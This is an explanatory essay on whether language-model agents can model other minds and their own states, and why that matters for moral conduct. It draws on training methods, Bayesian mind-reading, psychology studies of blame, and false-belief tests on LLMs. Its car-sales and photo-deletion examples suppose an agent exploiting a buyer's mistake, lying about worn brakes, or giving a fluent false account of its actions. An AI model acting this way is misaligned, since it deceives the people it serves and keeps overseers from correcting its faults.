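# Whether learned AI agents can model other minds and their own states, and what this means for their moral behaviour

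## What it means for a learned agent to model minds and to behave morally

A learned agent is an AI system that chooses its actions using a rule, called a policy, that it learned from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Many learned agents are now language models with tools and memory. They answer email, write and run software, and deal with people or other programs on somebody's behalf. This work requires some theory of mind, which psychologists define as the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from them. An agent also needs some understanding of itself, because if it misjudges what it knows or has done, it will mislead the people who rely on it. Researchers disagree about how much of either ability current systems have. They also disagree about moral behaviour. Much of an agent's good behaviour comes from imitating examples,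 and critics doubt that imitation can replace the way a person thinks through a hard case.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model starts out as a neural network with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix what it computes. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run it over a vast body of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) that the text contains. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, training maximises the sum

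L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the parameters. Developers filter the text beforehand for quality and for hateful content. Beyond that, nothing in the sum separates a true sentence from a false one, or advice from a parody of advice. It goes up whenever the model forecasts better what somebody wrote.

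A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. During this supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on a smaller and better-chosen dataset. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore classifies both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, the standard name for learning a policy by copying recorded behaviour.

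*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training such systems, gives as a rule of thumb that imitation can teach a model whatever a trainer can demonstrate, but not what a trainer can only judge. The model learns what the expert did without learning why it was good. In the moral case, a thousand examples of tactful refusals show what a tactful refusal looks like, but not how to weigh the considerations behind it, unless whoever wrote the examples included that reasoning.

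Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, think this underestimates fine-tuning. They prove that its objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. A fine-tuned model therefore implicitly contains a score for every token it might write. The researchers extracted these scores and trained the model further on them, and it did consistently better on tests of instruction-following than with fine-tuning alone. So a model learns more from examples than a habit of phrasing. It is harder to tell whether it learns the demonstrator's own standard, because many different scoring rules fit the same demonstrations.

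In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, the model learns from scores on its own outputs rather than by imitation. Training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, in which the model learns from an expert's responses. Often the scores come from a second network, the reward model, which has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. Sometimes a stronger language model supplies the preferences instead. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can give +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. No such checker exists for whether a model refused a request fairly or kept a secret properly, so developers who want to reward good conduct have to rely on the judgement of people or other models, and the model learns to behave in ways that those judges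 approve of.

Few agents are trained in only one way. *What Broke & Why* reports that its search agent needed a round of imitation first, because without it the model produced nothing well-formed enough to score. A finished agent's policy is shaped by every stage of training, and its behaviour alone rarely shows which stage a given habit came from.

Tools and memory turn the trained model into an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, passes the model's commands to a browser or a database, returns the results and repeats the loop until the task is done. After training, a model alone carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the harness stores notes and logs and puts the relevant ones back into the prompt. An agent's picture of its user may therefore be stored partly in a text file. The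 whole system can also have abilities that the model alone lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well with explicit reasoning and verification steps.

### Modelling another agent

A system can have some success among other agents without modelling them. The simplest methods of reinforcement learning assume that the environment follows fixed rules, and they treat other agents as part of that environment. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) shows where this fails with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. Suppose an opponent defects at random three times out of four. A learner that assumes this behaviour is fixed will find the best reply,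 which is to defect. The opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, copying whatever the learner did in the previous round. The learner's old policy no longer fits, and because it assumes a fixed opponent, it cannot represent what has changed. The survey ranks methods by how they handle this problem, from ignoring it, through forgetting old data and learning a model of the opponent, up to theory of mind, which here means reasoning about an opponent who is reasoning about oneself.

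For Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a model of another agent is a function. It takes in some part of the history of the interaction and returns a prediction: the other's next action, its type, its goals or its beliefs. The agent can then plan around the prediction. By this standard a tally of past moves is already a model. Theory of mind asks for more, namely that the prediction run through beliefs and desires, so that it still holds when the other person is mistaken about the facts. (Psychologists test for this with the false-belief test, which asks what someone will do who believes something untrue.)

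*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping from agents to models. Each model takes a description of a scene and returns a collection of "insights" about the agent in it, such as an intention, a likely decision or an emotional state. Cuzzolin adds that these outputs are always uncertain, since nobody observes another's mental states directly. The definition specifies the inputs and outputs but not the process that connects them, which is the subject of most of the dispute over language models.

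If another agent is also making predictions, its behaviour depends on what it expects the learned agent to do, so the learned agent cannot forecast that behaviour without also forecasting, to some extent, its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory based on this observation. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and update their beliefs about themselves in the same way as their beliefs about the world. The theorems about unlimited mutual prediction concern idealised reasoners that no real machine could run. The researchers also make a criticism that does not depend on this idealisation, which is that developers train a powerful predictor and then use it mainly as the starting point for reinforcement learning on past rewards, instead of using it to forecast how other agents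 are about to change.

### Inferring a belief and a desire from an action

Harold walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. The obvious explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open. But perhaps he is nearly sure it is closed and needs the book so badly that he tries anyway, or he already has a book under his arm and is heading for the night drop box. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use Harold to show why reading minds is hard in principle: many pairs of belief and desire produce the same behaviour, and a stronger desire can stand in for a weaker belief. (Anyone who tries to recover a demonstrator's standards from demonstrations has the same difficulty.)

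Their remedy is Bayes' rule. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) states it for mental states in general; for a belief and a desire, with the surroundings left out, it becomes

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The left side is the probability the observer wants to know, that of a belief and a desire given the action. The first factor on the right is the probability of the action if the person had that belief and that desire. The observer estimates it by assuming that people choose roughly sensible means to their ends. The second factor is the prior, the probability of the pair before the observer sees the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the product for every pair and divides each by the total, so that the results add up to one.

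An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Ana walks into an office kitchen with two closed cupboards, one holding tea and the other biscuits. An observer who knows her habits assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting tea and 0.4 to her wanting biscuits. The tea is in the left cupboard. Whichever she wants, the observer assigns 0.8 to her knowing this and 0.2 to her having the cupboards mixed up. People mostly open the cupboard where they expect to find what they want, so the observer assigns 0.9 to that choice and 0.1 to the other. Ana opens the left cupboard.

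| Ana wants | She believes the left cupboard holds | Prior | Chance of opening left | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | tea | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.79 |
| tea | biscuits | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| biscuits | tea | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| biscuits | biscuits | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.548, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that Ana wants tea has risen from 0.6 to 0.81. Then she looks at the tea, takes nothing and shuts the door. If someone who wanted tea would do this one time in twenty, and someone who wanted biscuits nineteen times in twenty, a second round of the same arithmetic puts the probability that she wants biscuits at 0.82. The probability that she had a false belief about which cupboard was which is now 0.57, up from 0.2 at the start.

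People seem to reason in something like this way. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed participants an animated student looking for lunch. The student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears anywhere in the scene. The researchers' model predicted these judgements. It extends the rule to what a person sees:

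Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, P is what the student perceives in it, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after looking (together B), D is his desires, and A is his action. A version of the model that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were could not reproduce the participants' inferences.

The same study distinguishes model-based from cue-based mind-reading. A model-based mind-reader uses a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer those beliefs and desires from what someone does. A cue-based one relies on learned associations, such as "people want what they reach for", and needs no notion of belief. In ordinary cases both give the same answers. Some AI systems are model-based by design. *AutoToM* (2025) describes one that proposes a Bayesian model for each question, adjusts it and then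 does the inference automatically. Standard language models are not built with such a procedure. Any such procedure would have to come from learning to predict text, and a correct answer about an ordinary case does not show whether a model has acquired one.

### Internal states and the ways of examining them

To look beyond a model's answers, researchers examine its internal state, meaning what its computation represents at a given moment. This state is recorded in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The word "state" here implies nothing about feeling or awareness.

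A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. In the story of Ana's kitchen, they could train one probe to detect where Ana thinks the biscuits are and another to detect where they really are. If both succeed, the model encodes the difference between her belief and the facts. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may have learned to solve the problem by itself, and that the information a probe finds may not affect what the model does.

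Researchers deal with the second worry by intervening on the model's activations. While the model is running, they delete a component, paste in activations from another run, or push the activations in a direction that a probe has found, and then check whether the output changes. If shifting the encoded belief from "left" to "right" makes the model predict that Ana will open the right-hand cupboard, the encoding affects the prediction. This is the strongest evidence available, but there is little of it. Intervening requires access to the model's parameters, so researchers outside the companies that own the leading models mostly study small ones. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no such experiment on theory of mind with agents in the middle of an interaction.

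A reasoning trace is the text, often long, that a model writes before its answer. The model generates the trace token by token, as it does the answer, and may leave out the factor that decided the answer. Because the trace is easy to read, readers can mistake it for a record of the computation.

### Representing, stating, acting and weighing

An agent is selling a used car for its owner, and the buyer wrongly believes that the brakes are new. At least four different things might be true of the agent, and discussions of whether AI "understands people" tend to treat them as the same thing.

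The agent may represent the buyer's belief, meaning its activations encode what she thinks about the brakes separately from the facts. Probes and interventions can provide evidence of this. It may be able to state the belief, answering correctly when asked what the buyer thinks. Researchers call this literal theory of mind, and most tests measure it. It may act on the belief without being asked, for instance by changing its price or bringing up the brakes, which is functional theory of mind. It may also give the buyer's mistake moral weight, treating it as a reason to correct her even if that hurts the sale.

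None of these guarantees the next. A model can encode a belief that never affects its answers, or describe the belief perfectly and then ignore it when negotiating. The step from acting to weighing is most often missed. An agent that notices the buyer's error and raises the price has shown excellent functional theory of mind while swindling her. An agent can also give full weight to a belief that the buyer does not hold and "correct" her on a point she had right. Most of this applies to an agent's own states as well. It may encode that it is unsure whether the brakes were ever replaced and still report that they were.

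Moral weight is the hardest of the four to test, because an agent can mention the brakes for different reasons. It may have learned to do so from thousands of sales dialogues in which honest sellers disclose defects. Or it may disclose because the buyer is wrong about something that could injure her. That would be a sign of moral competence, which is acting well because of the considerations that make the act right. Reflective moral reasoning also involves identifying the considerations in a case, weighing them, and revising a judgement or a principle when they conflict. As long as the sale resembles the dialogues in the training data, the agent will say the same thing about the brakes in all of these cases. Its behaviour can differ between them when the owner has told it to keep quiet, or when no training example covered that kind of defect.

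## Why moral conduct can depend on knowing other minds and one's own

Suppose the agent selling the car tells the buyer that the brakes are new, when in fact they are worn. If the agent represents them as worn and means her to think otherwise, it has lied. If the garage sent it the wrong invoice, it has made an honest mistake. A transcript of the sale could be identical in both cases. Many moral categories have this feature, and the argument that a well-behaved agent needs some theory of mind starts from it:

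1. Whether an act is a lie, a breach of confidence, a violation of consent or an innocent accident depends partly on what somebody believes, wants or intends.
2. The surface features of a situation (the words, movements and results that a recording would capture) do not settle what that person believes, wants or intends, especially in a new kind of situation.
3. An agent that chooses by surface features alone will therefore put some acts in the wrong category, and will sometimes do wrong as a result.

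Different moral questions depend on different minds. A lie, on the usual definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead, so an agent can reliably avoid lying only if its statements match its own beliefs. Whether repeating a secret breaches a confidence depends on what the person who shared it expected and on whether the listener already knows it. Consent depends on what a person understands and is willing to accept. An accident is innocent because of what the person who caused it believed and intended.

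Surface features are usually a good guide. Secrets often come with the words "don't tell anyone", and an agent can learn to keep quiet after those words without knowing why people keep secrets. But it will then repeat a patient's diagnosis if the patient didn't say those words, and it will refuse to discuss a surprise party a week after it took place. As with Ana and her cupboards, several combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same act. The most likely one depends on what the person has seen and heard. An agent that relies on a learned cue doesn't take this into account, so it is reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones.

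The argument depends largely on what counts as a surface feature. A system that takes in the whole history of a conversation, and has learned from enough conversations, might compute something that changes whenever the other person's belief changes. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function from history to prediction, so they would call that a model of the person. The argument therefore applies to policies that rely on a few shallow cues, not to learning from data in general, and it implies only that such policies will sometimes fail. An agent that only reorders printer paper may never meet a case in which the cue does not match the mental state.

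### Poison, sugar and blame

Psychologists have measured how closely people's moral judgements follow the beliefs and intentions of the person being judged. In the best-known story, Grace is touring a chemical factory with a friend, who asks for sugar in her coffee, and there is a container of white powder next to the coffee machine. The experimenters separately vary what the powder is and what Grace believes it is, which gives four versions of the story. *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used this design in a brain-scanning experiment, and many later studies have also used the design.

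The ratings below come from one of those later studies, *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012). Its comparison group was 25 men in a Wisconsin prison who did not meet the criteria for psychopathy. Each man read 48 stories, including Grace's, seeing only one version of each, and rated the act in each story from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

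| Grace believes the powder is | The powder is | Kind of act | Average rating, all stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| poison | poison | intentional harm | 1.40 |
| poison | sugar | attempted harm | 2.41 |
| sugar | poison | accidental harm | 3.84 |
| sugar | sugar | neutral act | 6.02 |

The men judged a failed attempt to harm more severely than an accident that hurt someone. Compared with the neutral act, changing only the belief lowered the rating by 3.6 points, and changing only the powder lowered it by 2.2. Tsoi and Young (2018) report the same order among adults generally in *Moral reasoning*, a review of this research.

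These results support the claim that moral categories depend on mental states. They give much weaker support to the claim about surface features, because the stories state what Grace believes. Readers only have to decide how much weight to give her belief. They don't have to infer it from her behaviour, the step that looks so hard in the example of Harold at the library door.

The 2.2-point difference between an accident and a neutral act is puzzling, since Grace means equally well in both. Philosophers call it moral luck when people blame someone for a result she did not choose. But in the accident, Grace's belief is also false. *How We Read People's Moral Minds* (Young, 2011) describes an experiment that separates the false belief from the bad result by adding a version in which Grace takes the poison for sugar and serves it, but her co-worker forgets to drink the coffee. Participants judged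 Grace in this version more like the Grace who kills than the one who serves real sugar. They apparently thought she should have known better than to trust an unfamiliar jar in a chemical factory. People therefore expect an agent to have good grounds for its beliefs before it acts, as well as good intentions, and an agent that never checks its beliefs can be at fault even when no harm results.

### When people give intention less weight

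In the 2007 experiment, a region called the right temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the right ear, responded most strongly to attempted harm, where Grace's belief is the reader's only basis for condemning her. Young's essay adds that participants with a stronger response there blamed accidents less. Both findings are correlations, so Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested whether the region contributes to moral judgement by interfering with it using magnetic pulses through the skull (*Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*).

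They ran two experiments. In one, participants received 25 minutes of stimulation and then judged two dozen stories. In the other, new participants received half-second bursts at the moment of judging. Every participant also received pulses to a nearby control region for comparison. In one story, as MIT News described it, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows to be unsafe, but she gets across. Participants found attempted harms like this more permissible when the pulses targeted the temporoparietal junction than when they targeted the control region. Even then, participants still judged attempted harms to be worse than accidents.

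The experiments had only 8 and 12 participants, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. Later work has confirmed the general effect better than the details. Leloup and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that results from stimulation studies with this design differ on whether the change appears in judgements of attempted harm or of accidents. Soutschek and Mattes (2025), in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, pooled 94 papers with 4,073 participants. Stimulating the region shifted both people's ability to tell their own mental states from other people's and their social decisions involving norms by about a third of a standard deviation (0.36). The effect on empathy was smaller (0.17) and not statistically significant. So disrupting people's ability to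 infer mental states shifts their moral judgement a little, roughly as one would expect if moral judgement relies partly on theory of mind.

A study of people who pass the standard tests is more telling for AI research. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, gave 13 autistic adults a set of false-belief stories and, for comparison, stories about out-of-date photographs, which involve a false picture of the world but nobody's mind. The autistic participants did as well as 13 non-autistic adults and answered as quickly. They and a new comparison group of 15 then rated 24 stories of the Grace type. The two groups did not differ reliably on intentional harms, attempted harms or neutral acts, but the autistic adults judged accidents more harshly (p < 0.009). The comparison group rated attempted harm as clearly worse than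 accidental harm, while the autistic participants showed no reliable difference between the two.

Moran and colleagues think that some autistic adults may pass false-belief tests by using reasoning strategies they have developed over the years, and that these strategies help less when they have to weigh a person's innocent belief against a friend's death. If so, someone can correctly state what another person believes and still give that belief less weight than others do in a moral judgement. Typical children go through a similar stage. According to Tsoi and Young, at about four they can say that Maxi will look for his chocolate where he left it, although his mother has since moved it. Yet at that age they still tend to blame a child who throws away a friend's cupcake because she mistook the bag for rubbish. Moran and colleagues cite evidence that children continue to become more willing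 to excuse accidents between the ages of five and eleven.

The autism result needs some caution because it comes from only thirteen people. In so small a group, the lack of a reliable difference between attempts and accidents does not show that they saw none. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* cites several studies that also found harsher judgements of accidents, and one that did not. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports a related pattern outside autism. Teenagers in institutional care were less willing than others to excuse accidents, and this was associated with weaker theory of mind. There is also no correct rating for Grace, as Moran and colleagues say, and some non-autistic people blame her severely too.

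These experiments all measure how people judge a stranger on paper, whereas the argument concerns how an agent behaves. Judgement and behaviour are connected, because an agent choosing what to do has to classify its own options much as the participants classify Grace's. But a person can classify options well and still behave badly, and psychologists have identified a group of people who seem to do this.

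### Reading minds without caring about them

Early research on psychopathy suggested that psychopaths do not really understand what makes an act wrong. The evidence came from a test that psychologists first designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second kind moral. When Blair gave the test to a small sample of psychopaths in 1995, they did not distinguish between the two. Surprisingly, they tended to say that breaking either kind of rule was wrong even with permission. One explanation was that they lacked empathy. Someone who does not respond to a victim's pain may not see it as a reason against an act that holds even when an authority allows the act, and so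 may treat all rules alike.

This account has not held up well. Later work by Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl with imprisoned offenders, cited by Young, Koenigs and colleagues, found no relationship between total psychopathy scores and performance on the test. Prisoners may also have a motive for condemning everything, which would produce the same answers without any defect in understanding. Philosophers and psychologists have criticised the test itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* discusses whether it works in other cultures and for violations less typical than hitting a classmate. Some researchers now think that psychopaths know society's rules but hold themselves to different standards. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers what they personally found acceptable and others what society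 would accept. The study's results suggest that both understanding and personal standards play a part.

The Grace stories let researchers study mind-reading separately. In the prison study by Young and colleagues, 20 psychopathic inmates rated the same 48 stories as the comparison group. The psychopaths rated attempted harms 2.40 on average and the others 2.41, and the groups' ratings of intentional harms and neutral acts did not differ reliably either. The groups diverged only on accidents, which the psychopaths rated more leniently, at 4.63 against 3.84. This is the reverse of the result for autistic adults in Boston. The difference is of borderline statistical significance when compared across participants, but much clearer across stories, because the psychopaths were more lenient on 37 of the 48. All the participants were white men from a single prison.

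The psychopaths evidently could use Grace's beliefs and intentions. Young and colleagues suggest that they were less affected by a victim's suffering than other people are, so they had little to weigh against Grace's innocent intention and judged her leniently. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in emotion, show a different failure. In one study described in Young's essay, all nine patients judged failed attempts to harm as less wrong than accidents. Moran and colleagues think such patients fully understand that Grace meant to poison her friend, but that her intention does not produce the emotional response that would make them condemn it.

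Theory of mind is therefore not enough for good conduct, and the comparison between groups is hard to reconcile with the view that it is the core of morality. The autistic adults gave Grace's innocent intention less weight than other people did, yet nothing in this research links autism with cruelty or fraud. The psychopathic inmates took full account of her intention, although psychopathy is associated with immoral and criminal behaviour. Like the agent that raises its price on noticing the buyer's mistake about the brakes, a swindler profits from theory of mind, and she can take more the better she understands her victim. The same would be true of a language model that learned to deceive. Understanding people better makes an agent more able to help or harm them, and something else has to determine which it does.

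### Rules, permissions and questions

An engineer might reply that agents can do without most of this knowledge. Suppose a man phones a clinic and asks its booking agent when his wife's next appointment is. The agent does not need to work out whether she would mind him knowing if it has a list of contacts she has named and a rule to give out her appointments only to her and to them. If he is not on the list, the agent can decline or message her to ask.

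This reply is strong in practice. A rule with a verified list will usually do better than an agent that guesses at the state of somebody's marriage, and it is far easier to audit. But the rule still depends on mental states. The clinic has it because patients care who knows about their health, and the staff who wrote it worked out in advance what patients would want in the cases they could foresee. Suppose the wife named her husband as a contact six years ago and has since left him. Her permission is still valid under the rule, although she no longer consents. An agent that noticed a new address and a request to stop sending letters to the old one would have reason to check with her, but it would recognize that reason only if it had some idea of what the list was for.

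Asking is better than a list because the answer comes from the person whose mind the agent needs to understand. But people cannot answer when they are unconscious, or when they do not understand what they are agreeing to. Sometimes the question itself gives the secret away. If an agent asks the husband whether he already knows about the referral, it reveals that there is one. An agent that asks about everything is useless, so it has to judge which matters the person would want to hear about. Rules can also fail by being too strict. An agent that refuses every disclosure will never betray a confidence, but it will also fail to tell an ambulance crew about an allergy.

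Duties differ in how much they depend on anybody's state of mind, and for some the engineer's substitutes are nearly all an agent needs.

| Duty | Whose state of mind matters | What can replace inference | Where the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill on time, keep to a spending limit | almost nobody's | a ledger, a hard limit in software | disputes over what the parties meant |
| Keep a confidence | the person who shared it, and the listener | access lists, labels on files | old permissions, secrets without a label |
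| Act only with consent | the person affected | asking, a signed form | misunderstanding, pressure, a change of mind |
| Correct a harmful mistake | the person who is mistaken | telling everyone the key facts | mistakes nobody anticipated |
| Respond fairly to harm that others do | the person who did it | testimony, records | missing or false accounts |
| Do not lie | the speaker | checking statements against sources | true statements chosen to mislead |

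A debtor's beliefs affect how much people should blame her for not paying a bill, but she owes the money whatever she believed. For a lie, by contrast, the speaker's belief determines whether she lied at all. People seem to be sensitive to differences of this kind. Young and Saxe (2011) compared harms, such as serving peanuts to a cousin with an allergy, with what psychologists call purity violations, such as sleeping with a long-lost sibling. Not knowing about the allergy excused the host a great deal, while not knowing about the family tie excused people much less. Tsoi and Young explain this by the norms' different purposes. Norms against harm regulate how people treat one another, so others' intentions matter, while purity norms protect a person from contamination, which does not depend on anyone's intentions. Whether or not that explanation is right, the evidence about Grace comes from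 a case of harm, so one cannot assume that mental states matter as much in every other part of morality.

So an agent with weak theory of mind can be safe in a job whose duties come mostly from the top of the table, if it has good rules and someone to ask. The case for better theory of mind grows stronger as more of the duties come from lower in the table and as the agent works longer without anyone to ask.

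### Why an agent's own states should be open to others

If moral judgement depends on what an agent believed and intended, people judging an AI agent must consider both, as readers of Grace's story do, but no text tells them what the agent believed. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of a customer's photographs. It may have mistaken the folder for a backup copy. It may have known what the folder was and thought the customer wanted it gone. It may have been trying to free up disk space and given the photographs no weight. Or the harness around the model may have sent a correct command to the wrong machine. Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the agent mistook the folder for a backup, it needs better information about the files. If it misread the customer's wishes, it needs a confirmation step. If its policy disregards the customer's property, the model needs to be retrained or withdrawn.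 If the harness was at fault, the model needs no correction, and retraining it would leave the fault in place.

Without access to an agent's states, developers can correct an output but not its cause. They need that access most when no harm has occurred. If Grace serves sugar believing it is poison, the result is the same as if she had known it was sugar. Similarly, an agent that attempts something harmful and fails, because a file was locked or a payment bounced, leaves no damage to investigate. Most people would rightly regard the attempt as serious, since the next one may succeed.

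The people an agent affects have a claim to know the beliefs and intentions behind its actions. Someone whose application it rejected, for example, cannot contest a false belief about her circumstances unless she is told about it. When people are not told what someone intended, they infer it from what they already think of that person. In an experiment that Tsoi and Young describe, participants played an investment game and then judged harmful things that the other players had supposedly done, such as shrinking a roommate's sweater. The descriptions did not mention intentions, and participants judged the acts more intentional and more blameworthy when the person had played unfairly. People will judge an agent whose states stay hidden in the same way, excusing a trusted agent's bad intentions and blaming a distrusted one for its accidents.

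Apology depends more directly on self-knowledge. People who apologise acknowledge what they did and what they knew at the time, and the person they wronged uses this to decide whether to forgive them. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* reviews findings that people whose brains distinguish more sharply between intended and accidental harm are more forgiving of accidents. An agent that has deleted a customer's photographs might write, "I didn't realise those were your only copies." If it did realise, or if it wrote the sentence only because people usually write such things in that situation, the customer is misled about what they are forgiving. This is true whether or not a machine can feel regret.

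Others could in principle use probes and interventions to learn about an agent's states without its cooperation. That would help the developer who wants to correct a fault, and perhaps the rejected applicant. It would not help a customer who asks mid-conversation whether the agent is sure, and it would not produce an apology, which the agent has to make itself. A log records that the agent deleted the folder at 14:02, and may include the reasoning text it wrote beforehand, but that text can leave out what led to the deletion. A fluent but false account does more damage than no account, because people stop looking once they have an explanation.

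Openness also has moral limits, and people do not owe one another a full report of their thoughts. It is doubtful that an AI agent has any privacy of its own to protect, but it holds other people's secrets. A booking agent that explained itself fully to every caller would reveal why it had hesitated over the husband. It can tell him that it is not allowed to share appointments. It should give the full explanation to the patient and to whoever at the clinic is responsible for the agent's actions.

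## Whether language models infer what others believe

A language model's literal theory of mind is its ability to say what someone else believes. Researchers usually measure it with the false-belief test, which psychologists devised for small children. Leading models now pass this test almost without error. Researchers disagree about what this means, because small changes to the story used in the test can still produce wrong answers, and because a model may be able to pass in ways a child cannot.

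### Maxi's chocolate

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells the story of Maxi, the best-known version of the false-belief test. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves for the playground. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard and then leaves too. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

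Putting the chocolate away gives Maxi a belief about where it is. He is at the playground when his mother moves it, so he doesn't find out that his belief has become false. The listener knows where the chocolate is now, but has to answer from Maxi's point of view. When Wimmer and Perner told the story to children in the early 1980s, none of those aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, where Maxi had left the chocolate. Among children aged four to six, 57% did, and among those aged six to nine, 86% did.

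One right answer proves little, because a guess has an even chance of being right and a child who always names the first cupboard in the story will also say "blue". Researchers therefore add a true-belief version, in which Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer is "green". They also vary the order in which the story mentions the cupboards. Someone who gets all the versions right must be using the fact that Maxi did or did not see the move. This is good evidence that they can distinguish what Maxi believes about the kitchen from what is true, but not that they can do anything useful with the distinction. Another common version uses a misleading label. Esther reads "vegetables" on a closed bag of sweets and doesn't look inside, and the question is what she thinks the bag contains.

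Stories like Maxi's are common in the text language models train on, so a model might also pass the test simply by learning that the character in such a story looks in the old place.

### Altered stories

Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that the best language models did as well on these tests as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of his stories, a character finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still predicted that the character would believe the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, partly attributes such errors to the fact that a system trained only on text has never seen a transparent object. Many of the errors go away if the prompt spells out what transparency implies.

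Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) turned Ullman's idea into a systematic test in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven scenarios by hand and altered each in up to ten ways, producing 1,088 questions. In one altered story, Esther receives a closed gift box that contains liquorice. The card says only that her parents are sure she will like the present. She once told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, so she should expect truffles. The researchers gave the questions to six open models from 2023 and 2024. They first asked for the answer alone, then asked each model to write down the character's belief after every sentence, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the alterations.

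| Story | Llama 3 70B, answer only | Llama 3 70B, step by step | Average of six models, answer only | Average of six models, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100 | 100 | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Irrelevant details added | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| A known trickster gives the information | 66.7 | 75.0 | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| The container is transparent | 42.9 | 57.1 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| The object changes by itself | 50.0 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 43.6 |
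| The character must infer the contents from people's tastes | 50.0 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 25.5 |
| The object is "on" a container, not "in" it | 20.0 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 24.2 |

Llama 3 answered every question about the ordinary stories correctly, but only one in five when the only change was a preposition. Guessing would have given about half, so a score that low suggests the model was answering as if it had been given the familiar story. Writing out the steps helped when the difficulty was a liar or a distraction, but lowered the average score when an early detail changed how the character should interpret everything after it. The individual figures are rough because most seem to rest on fewer than fifteen questions (42.9% is six out of fourteen). The researchers also collected no human answers, so we don't know how often people would make the same mistakes.

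None of those six models is a reasoning model, one trained by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before it answers. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model whose reasoning they could switch off. All of them got full marks on the basic false-belief story. The researchers then wrote new altered stories based on Ullman's principles, in case his own had entered the training data. On these, Claude scored 10 out of 14 with its reasoning on and 7 with it off, and the other models scored between 9 and 9.5.

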